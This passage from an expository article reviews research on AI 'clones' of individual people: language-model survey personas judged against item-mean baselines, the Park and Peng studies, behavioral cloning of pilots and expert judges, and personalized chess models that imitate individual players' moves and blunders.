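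The example assumes that people would give the same answers again. In practice, part of each deviation is noise, and researchers need answers from at least two occasions to separate it out. The full model for the answer of person *p* to question *i* on occasion *t* is

$$y_{pit} = m_i + a_p + b_{pi} + e_{pit}$$

where *m* is the item mean, *a* the person signal, *b* the person-by-item signal and *e* the noise. Only the noise changes between occasions. The correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions therefore estimates how much of the variance in deviations is stable.

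The names of the two signals are slightly misleading. The person signal is just a tendency to give high or low answers to everything. A conservative outlook raises someone's answers to some questions and lowers their answers to others, so most of its effect falls under the person-by-item signal. This signal includes a person's quirks, but also ordinary traits that a good clone might infer.

### Clones that mostly predict the average

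Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on using language models in place of human participants. Of the 52 that applied the method and supported it, only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. None of the six reported how well the item mean would have done. (Park and colleagues' 2026 version, which replaces the one in the review, does report the score of the most common answer.)

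They then made this comparison themselves with four public datasets, using models and predictions that other researchers had released:

| Dataset | Language model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study, 133 questions | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, 49 questions (accuracy on 17 tasks) | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 American election survey, 4 questions | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
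| 40 social science experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate in every row. The election survey's higher de-meaned R² came mostly from the questions about party and ideology, and was close to zero for patriotism. Accuracy can be compared only within a row because the rows define it differently.

A researcher can calculate an item mean only after other people have answered the question, and the language model had no such answers. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* left out baselines of this kind for that reason. The comparison is unfair if the issue is which method a researcher should use for a new question. But accuracy still isn't good evidence that a clone captures its source person, because a prediction that uses no information about that person scores higher.

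The clones' predictions contain some information specific to the people they are modeled on. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the mega-study predictions to other participants in the same study, de-meaned R² fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04% across 10,000 reassignments.

Noise, which no clone could predict, explains only part of the clones' error. Twin-2K-500 participants had answered the 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart. Stable signal accounted for 61.2% of the variance in their deviations and noise for 38.8%. A perfect predictor could therefore reach a de-meaned R² of 61.2%, but the clones reached 5.3%. Using a person's first answers to predict their second would score about 37% (0.612 squared), because the first answers also contain noise.

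Of the 61.2 points of stable signal, 6.4 were person signal, which reflects someone's general tendency, and 54.8 were person-by-item signal, which reflects how their answers to particular questions differ from that tendency. The clones recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers recovered 88% and 58%, respectively. So the clones were worst at predicting the question-specific differences that make up most of what is stable about individuals in these data.

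Either the clones' records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. Ahn and colleagues don't settle which, but one of their comparisons suggests the model is partly responsible. They used the same records in a *ridge regression*, a simple linear model that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. For each question, they trained it on other participants' records and answers, then used it to predict the answers of people not in the training data. Its de-meaned R² was 15.4% for Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% for the mega-study, two to three times the clones' scores.

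The regression had access to other people's answers, so the comparison with the clones is uneven, but it does show that the records contain more information than the clones extracted. The 15.4% is also well above the 6.4% that the person signal could explain alone, so the records must contain some person-by-item signal. But 15.4% is only a quarter of the stable variance. The rest may depend on facts the questionnaires didn't cover, or on relationships too complicated for a linear model.

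More information about the person helped the clones a little. In the mega-study, de-meaned R² rose from 0.1% with no personal information to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. Other models given the full record, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 2.2% and 3.4%.

Fine-tuning made models less faithful in both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after it. In the mega-study, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers made its spread much more realistic, raising the median ratio from 0.63 to 0.93. Judged by spread alone, fine-tuning would have seemed to work. But the person-by-item signal the model recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points of the variance in deviations. For Twin-2K-500, it fell from 5.7 to 0.5 points. The models' average answers to each question also tracked the human averages less closely than before.

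A fine-tuned model can also look better than it is when it is tested on studies used in its training. In the experiments dataset, one fine-tuned version reached a de-meaned R² of 7.6% on the 170 studies used in its training and 0.7% on the 40 studies kept out of it. GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning scored 1.5% on the first set and 1.8% on the second.

These results cover only a few training procedures, and one was a light fine-tuning on 500 people, with few details published, so they don't show that fine-tuning must erase individual differences. Fine-tuning made Park and colleagues' clones more accurate. Even without it, their interview clones, which Ahn and colleagues did not test, were clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. "Item-mean surrogate" therefore fairly describes the models in the four datasets, but not every clone.

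### Uses that don't require individual fidelity

The best reply to these results is that many users of clones don't care about individuals. A company that wants to know which of two package designs people prefer needs only the two averages, so it doesn't matter if the clones of Ana and Ben have swapped answers. Sambandam and Netzer (2025), in *The Case for Synthetic Data*, argue that the evidence already supports certain uses in consumer research, although they don't expect artificial respondents to fully replace people soon. Ahn and colleagues agree that a study of averages needs only accurate item means. Across the 133 mega-study questions, the clones' averages correlated at 0.77 with the human averages, which is high enough to roughly predict which questions will get high answers.

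In the mega-study, the clones' average answer to a question was off by 0.35 human standard deviations. The average from a survey of *n* people has an expected squared error of 1/*n* of the variance. Since 0.35² is about 0.12, the clones' average is roughly as accurate as a survey of eight people. Peng and colleagues put the number at about ten. Adding more clones won't improve the average much, because the error comes mainly from a bias that the clones share. The average is still useful for a quick check before a real survey, but it is a poor basis for a close decision between two designs.

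Research on how opinions are distributed needs accurate extremes as well as accurate averages. For example, a city may want to know how many residents strongly oppose a new road. In three of the four datasets, the models' answers were too narrowly spread, with median ratios between 0.49 and 0.63. The distributions also had the wrong shape, so widening them would not have been enough to correct them.

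A more ambitious use is to survey fewer people and let clones make up the difference. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested this with an established statistical method. A researcher surveys *n* people, obtains clone answers for them and for *N* others, and estimates the human average as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda \hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(y_j - \lambda \hat{y}_j\right)$$

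The first term averages the clones' answers for people who were not surveyed. The second corrects that average using the clones' errors for people who were surveyed, and λ sets how much weight the clones get. If every clone is 10 points too low, the correction removes the bias. The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between clones' and people's answers within the question. Even with unlimited clones, the method can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ².

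This reverses the ranking from the three-person example. The clones that scored 92.5 would be very useful here because their bias is easy to correct, while the item means that scored 93.3 would add nothing. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance falls by 4% at best, equivalent to adding about 42 people to a survey of 1,000.

Wang and colleagues measured this correlation in 12 behavioral experiments from Twin-2K-500, comparing only people in the same experimental condition. The median correlation was 0.028. In an experiment on the wording of choices, the average effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and a fairly close 0.94 for their clones, but the correlation was 0.003. The strongest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the clones' average effect was in the wrong direction.

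They also simulated studies that had recruited only 90% of the participants they needed. For clones to make up the missing 10%, ρ² must be above 0.1, which means a correlation above about 0.32. At the original sample sizes, the clones failed to make up the shortfall in all 500 simulated attempts for each of the 12 experiments. So using fewer human participants does require clones that are faithful to individuals, even when the researcher only wants an average.

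Clones used to test a draft questionnaire or get a first impression of public opinion don't need to be faithful to each individual. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* likewise describes them as most useful for designing surveys. These uses may not even require cloning real people, since a general model may already supply most of the averages. But individual fidelity is essential for a clone that answers someone's email or helps a family work out what treatment an unconscious relative would have wanted. The relative may have agreed with most people about nearly everything but held an unusual view about life support.

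## How closely current clones follow their source persons

Two large American studies have compared clones with their source people one by one, with opposing conclusions. Park and colleagues found that clones built from interviews and surveys come close to matching a person's answers as consistently as the person repeats them. In a mega-study published in *Science Advances* in 2026, Peng and colleagues found that clones were hardly more accurate than models that knew only demographic facts. Both studies are careful, and they agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Their results probably differ mainly because they asked different questions and scored the answers differently.

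### The favorable case

Park and colleagues' headline result, first reported in 2024, was a normalized accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. This means the clones matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers when retested, not that they matched 85% of all answers. Peng and colleagues objected that outsiders couldn't tell how much the interviews had already covered the test questions.

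Park and colleagues have since checked all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions for overlap. They removed 27 survey questions that participants had been asked almost directly in the interview, such as whether their mother had worked for pay. On the remaining 150 questions, interview clones built with the older model, GPT-4o, matched 65.6% of people's answers, a normalized accuracy of 0.83. Demographic personas built with the same model already scored 0.71.

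The current version, from November 2026, reports plain accuracy and uses Claude Opus 5.5 for everything except the fine-tuned model:

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Personality: correlation within a person | Economic games: average error (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
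| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned open model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Out of 150 survey questions, a demographic persona matches about 91 of a person's answers, a clone with both kinds of data matches about 109, and the person matches about 119 when retaking the survey two weeks later. The clone closes roughly 65% of the gap between the persona and the retest. Interview clones came closest to people on background and work, where they matched 80% of answers and the retest matched 86%. They did worst on confidence in institutions, where they matched 61% and the retest matched 74%.

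Changing the base model from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by about four points for every kind of clone, and demographic personas gained almost as much as clones given an interview and survey answers. This suggests that the newer model is better at predicting how Americans in general answer the survey, rather than at using what a particular person has said.

On personality, demographic personas had an average error of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the sample's average profile, despite a correlation of 0.73. Clones with both kinds of data had an error of 0.47, and people's own retest error was 0.30. Here too, the richer data closed about half of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency.

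In the economic games, no clone prompted with richer data had a lower average error than demographic personas, which did about as well as predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture the values people express but not how those values affect their behavior when money or reputation is at stake. The fine-tuned model's lower error doesn't show that it captured individual differences, because it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

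Academic researchers can check some of this work by applying for participants' survey answers and the clones' predictions, but Park and colleagues have not released the interviews, so nobody else can rebuild the interview clones. Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior, after designing the study and collecting the data.

### Eight distortions

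Clones that match many individual answers can still be inaccurate as a group. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier research had found in simulated people. They calculated how much of the gap between demographic personas and real people closed when the model had both an interview and survey answers.

| Distortion | How they measured it | Demographic personas | Clones with both | People | Gap closed |
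|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Shift in a question's average, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Compressed variance | Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distorted distributions | Distance between answer distributions, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Over-correlated answers | Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
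| Collapse onto one dimension | Share of variance that a single dimension explains | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects | Size of effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality | Excess toward the choice that earns most | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

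The median share closed was 53.5%. With the fine-tuned model it was 69.3%, though hyper-rationality didn't improve there either.

Over-correlation, collapse onto one dimension and ideological sorting are closely related. Real people hold mixtures of views. Someone may want stricter gun laws and also favor prayer in public schools, for example, but a model that classifies this person as liberal will tend to give the liberal answer to both questions. A demographic persona's ideology therefore predicts its other opinions far better than a real person's ideology predicts that person's.

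Some distortion comes from making a best guess, whatever the method. Park and colleagues trained decision trees on other participants' answers, and the trees' predictions had 0.85 times the spread of people's answers, almost the same as the clones' 0.87. Correlations between questions were 1.45 times as strong as people's for the trees, 1.74 times for the clones and 2.83 times for demographic personas. So the language model may not be the cause of the clones' remaining loss of spread, but it probably causes part of their excess correlation.

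The inflated effects could badly mislead researchers who used clones to plan experiments. In one of the five experiments, participants imagined being denied a bonus and predicted whether they would be less upset if a coin flip had decided it than if another person had. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations for people and 2.71 for clones with both kinds of data. A researcher who relied on the clones would recruit four people for a study that needs 45. Fine-tuning brought the typical effect down to the right size, but only after training on other participants' answers to the same experiments, and the tuned model predicted no effect for the bonus experiment.

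These distortion measures are more exploratory than the main comparison. Park and colleagues preregistered the test of interview clones against demographic personas, which means they publicly recorded the plan beforehand. They added the distortion measures and the clones with survey answers later.

### The skeptical case

Peng and colleagues put new questions to the participants of Twin-2K-500, a dataset that several of the researchers had helped create. The 23 authors, who work on different subjects, together designed 19 studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and political donations. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of the original participants took part in at least one study. Each clone received the same questions as its source person, in the same versions, along with about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier survey answers.

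The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They scored clones by range-based accuracy and by the correlation across people.

| Information given to the model | Range-based accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None; random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person (an "empty persona") | 0.734 | 0.080 |
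| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Two and a half hours of survey answers added 0.002 to the accuracy of a demographic persona, a difference well within chance. (The empty persona's correlation is above zero because participants saw different versions of some questions, and the model responded to those differences.)

The correlation is more favorable, as it was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. The clones' answers therefore gave some indication of who would answer higher, but a correlation of 0.197 is weak, about as strong as the one between people's height and intelligence.

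Using other base models or fine-tuning did not help much. Peng and colleagues found the highest correlation, 0.232, with ordinary GPT-4.1 when its randomness was set to zero. Clones tracked people better on cognitive tasks and questions about dealing with technology, and worse on politics.

Experience with people or with AI may not be enough to predict where clones will go wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for people and for their clones. The human effects fell within the statistical margin of the experts' predictions in all five experiments, but the clones' effects fell outside it in three.

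### How much comes from the model and the group

Peng and colleagues then identified five patterns in the clones' errors. Two are biases in the clones' answers, one concerning ideology and the other excessive rationality. The remaining three concern how well a clone distinguishes its source person from everyone else.

*Insufficient individuation* means that clones stay too close to the base model. Peng and colleagues describe the base model's answer as a starting belief that the person's record should update, but the record changes the clones' answers too little. The clones' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a clone's answer was on average closer to the empty persona's answer (0.175 away) than to the person's (0.252 away).

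*Stereotyping* means falling back on what is typical of people with the same demographics. Here the clone was given hundreds of other answers, yet its answer was usually close to that of a persona given only the 14 demographic facts, at a distance of 0.132.

These distances make the clones look worse than they are. A person's answers include some inconsistency that no model could predict, while two predictions from the same model share its tendencies. The predictions could therefore be close to each other and far from the person's answers even if both were good. The near-tie in accuracy between clones and demographic personas is better evidence of stereotyping, because accuracy is measured against the person's answers.

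Park and colleagues repeated these tests on their own clones, using people's retest answers as a reference. When clones with both kinds of data gave a different answer from a model given no information about the person, they were right 67% of the time. Demographic personas were right only 49% of the time when they differed from that model.

Stereotyping was harder to remove. Interview clones agreed with the demographic persona 72% of the time and with their source person 69% of the time. Only clones with both kinds of data agreed with their source person more often (73%) than with the persona (69%). People's own retest answers agreed with the persona just 60% of the time, so even the best prompted clones were noticeably more typical of their group than their source people were.

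The third pattern is *representation bias*, which means that clones copy some groups better than others. Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each clone's accuracy from its source person's demographics. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and religious attendance. Clones could therefore seem reliable when tested on university graduates but be less accurate for people without degrees.

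Some of the clones' errors may come from inconsistency in people's own answers. In Park and colleagues' data, the groups whose answers were hardest to predict also changed their answers most over two weeks. For demographic personas, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 percentage points. For clones with both kinds of data, it was 2.7 points, compared with a 3.5-point gap in people's own consistency. The gap by political ideology fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, so richer data does not help every group equally.

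### Why the results diverge

Neither interviews nor a newer model can explain the disagreement. Park and colleagues' clones gained about nine points over demographic personas from survey answers alone, the kind of data Peng and colleagues used. An interview and survey answers together still added 12 points with GPT-4o, an older model than the one in the mega-study.

The choice of measure explains part of it, because range-based accuracy can rise very little even when clones get much better at telling people apart. For a mega-study question about feeling a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation across people from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The near-tie between 0.748 and 0.746 is therefore weak evidence that the clones learned nothing about individuals.

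Park and colleagues' personality figures have the opposite problem, because they are correlations within a person. The interview clones' correlation was 0.83 within a person but 0.56 across people. In the economic games, it was 0.48 within a person and 0.11 across people.

But scoring can't explain all of the difference. On the General Social Survey, clones with both kinds of data had correlations across people of 0.64 for questions with ordered answers and 0.76 for yes/no questions. These are *latent* correlations, which estimate how strongly the attitudes behind the answers are related and are usually higher than ordinary ones, but they are still far above the mega-study's 0.197. Kinzinger and Hartmann also tested their German clones on other questions from the survey that supplied the data, and the correlation was 0.59.

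The more important difference is probably how closely the test questions were related to what the person had already said. Park and colleagues' survey clones could use a person's view of sex between teenagers to predict the same person's view of sex before marriage. The clones in the mega-study had to predict an opinion about surcharges or a news article from personality tests, economic choices and reasoning problems.

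Park and colleagues' data fit this explanation. By Opus 5.5's count, the interviews stated or implied 41% of the General Social Survey answers, 53% of the personality answers and 5.5% of the choices in the games. After correction for inconsistency, the interview clones' correlations across people were 0.66 for ordered survey questions, 0.61 for personality and 0.19 for the games. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were just three kinds of test and the games also differ from the surveys in involving choices with real money.

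Timing may also matter. Park and colleagues' participants gave the survey answers used to build their clones in the same wave as the answers the clones had to predict. When the clones were scored against answers given two weeks later, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.7% for survey clones but only from 69.4% to 68.5% for interview clones. Perhaps some of the survey clones' advantage came from participants' mood or response habits on the day. In the mega-study, participants answered the new questions in separate, later studies.

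Training on other people's answers to the same questions explains less than it might seem to. The fine-tuned model that scored 75.2% had this training and the clones in the mega-study did not, so it is not fair to compare their results. However, the prompted clones that scored 72.8% also lacked this training, and they still did far better than demographic personas.

The mega-study also shows that such training might have achieved little there. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 participants' full records and their answers to the same question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and new participants' answers stayed below 0.29. Unless a much better method exists, the records contained little information relevant to the new questions.

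The two studies had similar results when clones were compared with statistical models trained on people's answers. In the mega-study, a clone ranked people about as well as a model trained on roughly 180 people's answers to the question, though by range-based accuracy it did only as well as a model trained on about 75. In Park and colleagues' study, decision trees trained on 200 people's answers matched 69.8% of survey answers, about the same as survey or interview clones. The language models may therefore have been similarly good at using a person's record in both studies, and the mega-study's questions may have been much harder to predict from it.

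### A test that could decide

The two studies are consistent with two interpretations. The favorable one is that a rich record lets a language model form a general picture of the person, which it can apply to unfamiliar questions. The skeptical one is that the record mainly helps with questions close to what the person has already said, and that on other questions the clone falls back on the base model's default answers and those typical of the person's demographic group.

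Some evidence supports each reading. When an interview neither stated nor implied the answer to a survey question, Park and colleagues' interview clones were still five points more accurate than demographic personas. That supports the idea of a general picture, although Opus 5.5 labeled which answers were stated or implied and may have missed clues that it used when acting as the clone. The economic games and the small advantage of the full record in the mega-study support the skeptical reading.

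As an easy first check on the mega-study's public data, researchers could have people who haven't seen the results rate how directly the participants' records bear on each of the 164 outcomes. If the skeptical reading is right, the clones' advantage over demographic personas should come almost entirely from outcomes the records bear on directly.

The decisive test would ask the same people both General Social Survey questions and the mega-study's questions, each on two occasions. These participants would already have interviews and full survey records. The researchers would finalize the clones beforehand, without training them on anyone's answers to either set. They would score both sets by the correlation across people between the clones' answers and the participants' own, corrected for each person's inconsistency, and compare the clones' scores with those of demographic personas.

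If the clones kept most of their advantage on the mega-study's questions, the weak results so far would have come from the original records or the way the researchers used them. If the advantage nearly vanished for the same clones that did well on the General Social Survey, the skeptical reading would be right. Someone who wanted a clone to answer for them would then have to supply information about each subject it might be asked about.

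## Copying a person's mistakes in skill and judgment

Most survey questions about opinions have no right answer, so they can't show whether a clone repeats its source person's mistakes. Diagnoses, chess moves and a pilot's control inputs can be wrong, and researchers have modeled individuals making such decisions since the 1960s. Their models often left out a person's occasional slips but kept the systematic errors, largely because random errors tend to cancel out when a model is fitted to many decisions.

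### How a clone picks an action

A policy only gives a probability for each action, so a clone also needs a *decoding rule* to choose one. It can always take the most likely action, or it can *sample*, which means picking an action at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose someone errs 30% of the time in one situation and 70% of the time in another. Each situation has one right and one wrong action, and the clone has learned both rates exactly.

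| Decoding rule | Clone's errors where the person errs 30% of the time | Clone's errors where the person errs 70% of the time | Choices that match the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest action | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 16% | 84% | 64% |
| Plain sampling | 30% | 70% | 58% |

*Temperature*, a common setting in language models, makes likely actions more likely when it is below 1. At 0.5, the model squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so an error rate of 30% becomes 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%.

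A clone that always takes the most likely action never makes an error that the person makes only occasionally in a given situation, and always makes one that is the person's most common choice there. Sampling from the clone's predicted probabilities reproduces both error rates, but it matches the fewest of the person's actual choices because the clone's random errors rarely occur when the person's do. A builder who picks the decoding rule that matches the most choices will therefore get the one that distorts the person's error rates most.

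A clone that always picks a person's most likely move can fail to reproduce even frequent errors if those errors take different forms. For example, if someone in a given position plays the right move 40% of the time and each of three wrong moves 20% of the time, they err 60% of the time, but the clone always plays the right move.

The result also depends on what the record includes. Imagine a chess player who is short of time in a quarter of rook endings. The player errs in 90% of those and 10% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 30%. If the record leaves out the clock, the errors look like slips, and a clone that always picks the player's most likely move never errs. If the record includes the clock, the same clone errs whenever the player is short of time.

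### Models of expert judges

Psychologists studied the same problem in experts who make judgments from a fixed set of facts. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had each used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings, which gave a weight for each of the 11 scores. These models did not use the patients' actual diagnoses.

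The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their models' ratings averaged 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. The advantage mostly held for new patients. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, the model was more accurate than the psychologist in 72% of the comparisons.

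A regression always gives the same rating to the same scores, while a psychologist gets tired, bored or distracted. But a regression also misses anything useful the psychologist noticed in combinations of scores. Goldberg used an established equation to weigh the two effects:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$$

Here *R*ₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses (0.46), and *R*ₛ is how well the model predicts the psychologist's ratings (0.77 on average). *G* is the correlation between the model's predictions and those of the best formula (0.68). *C* is the correlation between the part of the diagnoses and the part of the ratings that linear formulas can't explain (0.08).

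With these averages, the two terms for the judge are about 0.24 and 0.05, which sum to roughly the observed 0.28. The model loses the 0.05 but gains 0.07 because its judgments are perfectly consistent.

The same figures indicate how much systematic error the models kept. With ideal weights, *G* would be 1 and a model would score 0.46. The typical model scored 0.15 lower because it used its psychologist's weights, whereas the net gain from modeling was only 0.03. Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that a model built from several judges will share any misconception common to those judges about the value of a piece of information.

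Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation to 0.35, and a model of this average scored slightly lower, at 0.33. The averaging had already canceled most of the inconsistency, so modeling had little left to remove. (It also canceled the psychologists' individual quirks, so it wouldn't help someone who wants a clone of one of them.)

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, called these models of judges *bootstrapping* models and treated it as established that they outperform the judges. But the paper's subtitle refers to "the superiority of random linear models to real judges." Even a formula with random weights can beat an expert, as long as each weight has the correct sign. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes how equal weights helped decide which bullet the Denver police should use.

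This weakens the case for calling a bootstrapping model a clone. The model may beat its judge simply because it is linear and consistent, even if it captures little about how that judge thinks. To show that it captures the individual, a researcher would have to check that it predicts its own judge better than another judge's model does. Chess researchers later ran this kind of test.

### Pilots and the clean-up effect

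Donald Michie, who coined the term behavioral cloning, had noticed by 1969 that a copy could outperform the person it learned from. A person balanced a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right, while a program recorded each push. The program divided the possible situations into "boxes" and afterward followed the likeliest-action rule, always making the push that the person had made more often in that box. In a passage that Michie reprints in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (1995), he and a co-author predicted that the person's errors would be "averaged out."

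Researchers call this the *clean-up effect*. According to a review that Michie cites, it appeared in all four tasks that researchers had tried: pole balancing, flying a simulated plane, operating a simulated crane and scheduling telephone lines. A few years later, Bratko, who co-wrote the review, wrote in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (1997) that the effect appeared only occasionally in each task.

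*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the most elaborate experiments, in which three people each flew a simulated plane 30 times through the same seven stages, from takeoff to landing. The flights produced about 90,000 recorded events. The researchers built a separate autopilot from each pilot's data because people fly the same route differently. One pilot might hold a steady altitude with the throttle, while another keeps adjusting the elevators.

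Each autopilot consisted of decision trees, or nested if-then rules. For example, one takeoff rule raised the nose to a certain angle. A tree that fits every recorded action also fits the pilot's fidgeting and moments of inattention, so the researchers *pruned* it by cutting off branches near its ends. They kept pruning until the autopilot could no longer control the plane, then used the smallest version that still worked. The pruned autopilot flew very smoothly. Michie and Camacho (1994) likewise report in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* that autopilots for a simulated F-16 kept the plane under tighter control than the pilot they copied.

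The clean-up effect in the first flight experiment therefore came partly from the researchers' goal, which was to select trees that flew well. Nobody checked whether a heavily pruned tree still flew badly in the same places as its pilot.

In all four tasks, the best clones came from one person's records. Goldberg found that averaging 29 psychologists' ratings improved accuracy, but different pilots' habits may not combine as well as ratings do. The average of a high and a low rating is a sensible moderate rating, while a plane that follows one pilot's throttle habits and another's elevator habits may not fly properly.

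Removing errors doesn't always improve performance. Michie describes a version of the pole-balancing task in which players scored mainly by moving the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. The clone stayed near the middle, as the human expert did, and balanced the pole more accurately. But it scored poorly because it didn't make the expert's small errors and the pushes that corrected them, which had carried the expert's cart back and forth across the middle.

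A clone can also do a task well but differently from the person it copies. Bratko had eight students learn to bring a cart to the middle of its track while keeping a pole balanced on it. Two who succeeded then spent about a week trying to write their strategy as a computer program, but none of their programs worked. One of the two later ran a learning program on two short recordings of the student's own control and obtained several successful controllers. The one Bratko examined changed the direction of the push about five times as often as the student did, and it moved the cart more like a textbook controller would.

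Bratko got closer to the student's strategy by describing the situation more coarsely and adding some history. The new record showed which way the pole was leaning and rotating, and which way the student had just been pushing. From this, another learning program recovered a simple habit of pushing in one direction until the pole had swung back to nearly upright. The original record gave only the current positions and speeds and could not express this habit directly, so pruning had probably not erased it from the earlier clone.

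These clones also failed in ways that the people they copied didn't. Bain and Sammut note that a clone could fail entirely in situations outside the range of its training data, and Camacho and Brazdil (2001) report the same lack of robustness in both the original flight experiments and the F-16 work. Training with added noise made clones somewhat more robust. A pilot's slips may have helped in the same way, since the record of a slip usually includes the recovery.

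### Cloning 400 chess players

Chess programs have outplayed every human for about two decades, so they can grade a human move by how much it lowers the player's chance of winning. Players also leave huge public records of their games. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the games of 400 amateurs on the website Lichess to build a model of each player.

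The researchers started from Maia, a neural network that predicts the move a typical human chess player would make, not the best move. It has nine versions for different skill levels. For each player, they fine-tuned a copy on 80% of the player's games and tested it on other games by the same player. They ignored the first five moves by each side because players often repeat their openings.

The personal models predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more of a player's moves than the best-matching general version of Maia. This advantage lasted throughout the game. After 15 moves by each side, only 0.02% of positions had appeared in the training data, so the models weren't simply repeating the player's past moves.

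But the personal models needed many games from each player to outperform general Maia. With 1,000 games per player, they predicted moves less accurately, at 49.7% against 52.7%. With 5,000 games, they reached 55.0% against 53.2%, and with 40,000 they reached 58.0% against 52.8%. The researchers suspect that the models trained on 1,000 games had fitted chance patterns in each player's record.

The researchers defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by more than 10%. About a third of all moves met this definition. Every model predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones, but the personal models were more accurate than general Maia at every level of move quality, including serious blunders.

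The researchers then used the models to identify players. They ran all 400 models on 100 games by one player and picked the model that predicted the most moves correctly. That model belonged to the right player 98.3% of the time, and 98.9% of the time when they used only the blunders.

Purely random slips couldn't identify anyone, so the players' blunders must include systematic errors that differ from person to person, and the models had learned some of them. A simple classifier that used only how much each move weakened the player's position never identified more than 1.4% of players. Which mistakes someone makes therefore seems far more distinctive than how bad they are.

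McIlroy-Young and colleagues conclude that mistakes are the most distinctive moves. The rise from 98.3% to 98.9% is weak support for this, since it amounts to only two or three players out of 400. It is more impressive that blunders, only about a third of the moves, identified people so well.

Identifying a player is also much easier than copying one. If a model predicts 55% of its own player's moves and 50% of anyone else's, it will get about 200 more predictions right over 100 of its player's games (about 4,000 moves) than over 100 of someone else's. Chance would typically shift the total by only about 32. The model can therefore identify its player almost always, even though it mispredicts nearly half of that player's moves.

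### Learning from 20 games

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take about 1,000 hours. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes Maia4All, which reduces the number of games needed to imitate a player from 5,000 to 20. The system represents each player as a list of numbers, like the short personality vectors described earlier, that steers a shared model.

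The researchers first trained the model on "prototype" players at all levels of skill who had long records. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose moves look most similar, and a weighted average of their vectors becomes the starting point for the new player's vector. Further training adjusts only that vector.

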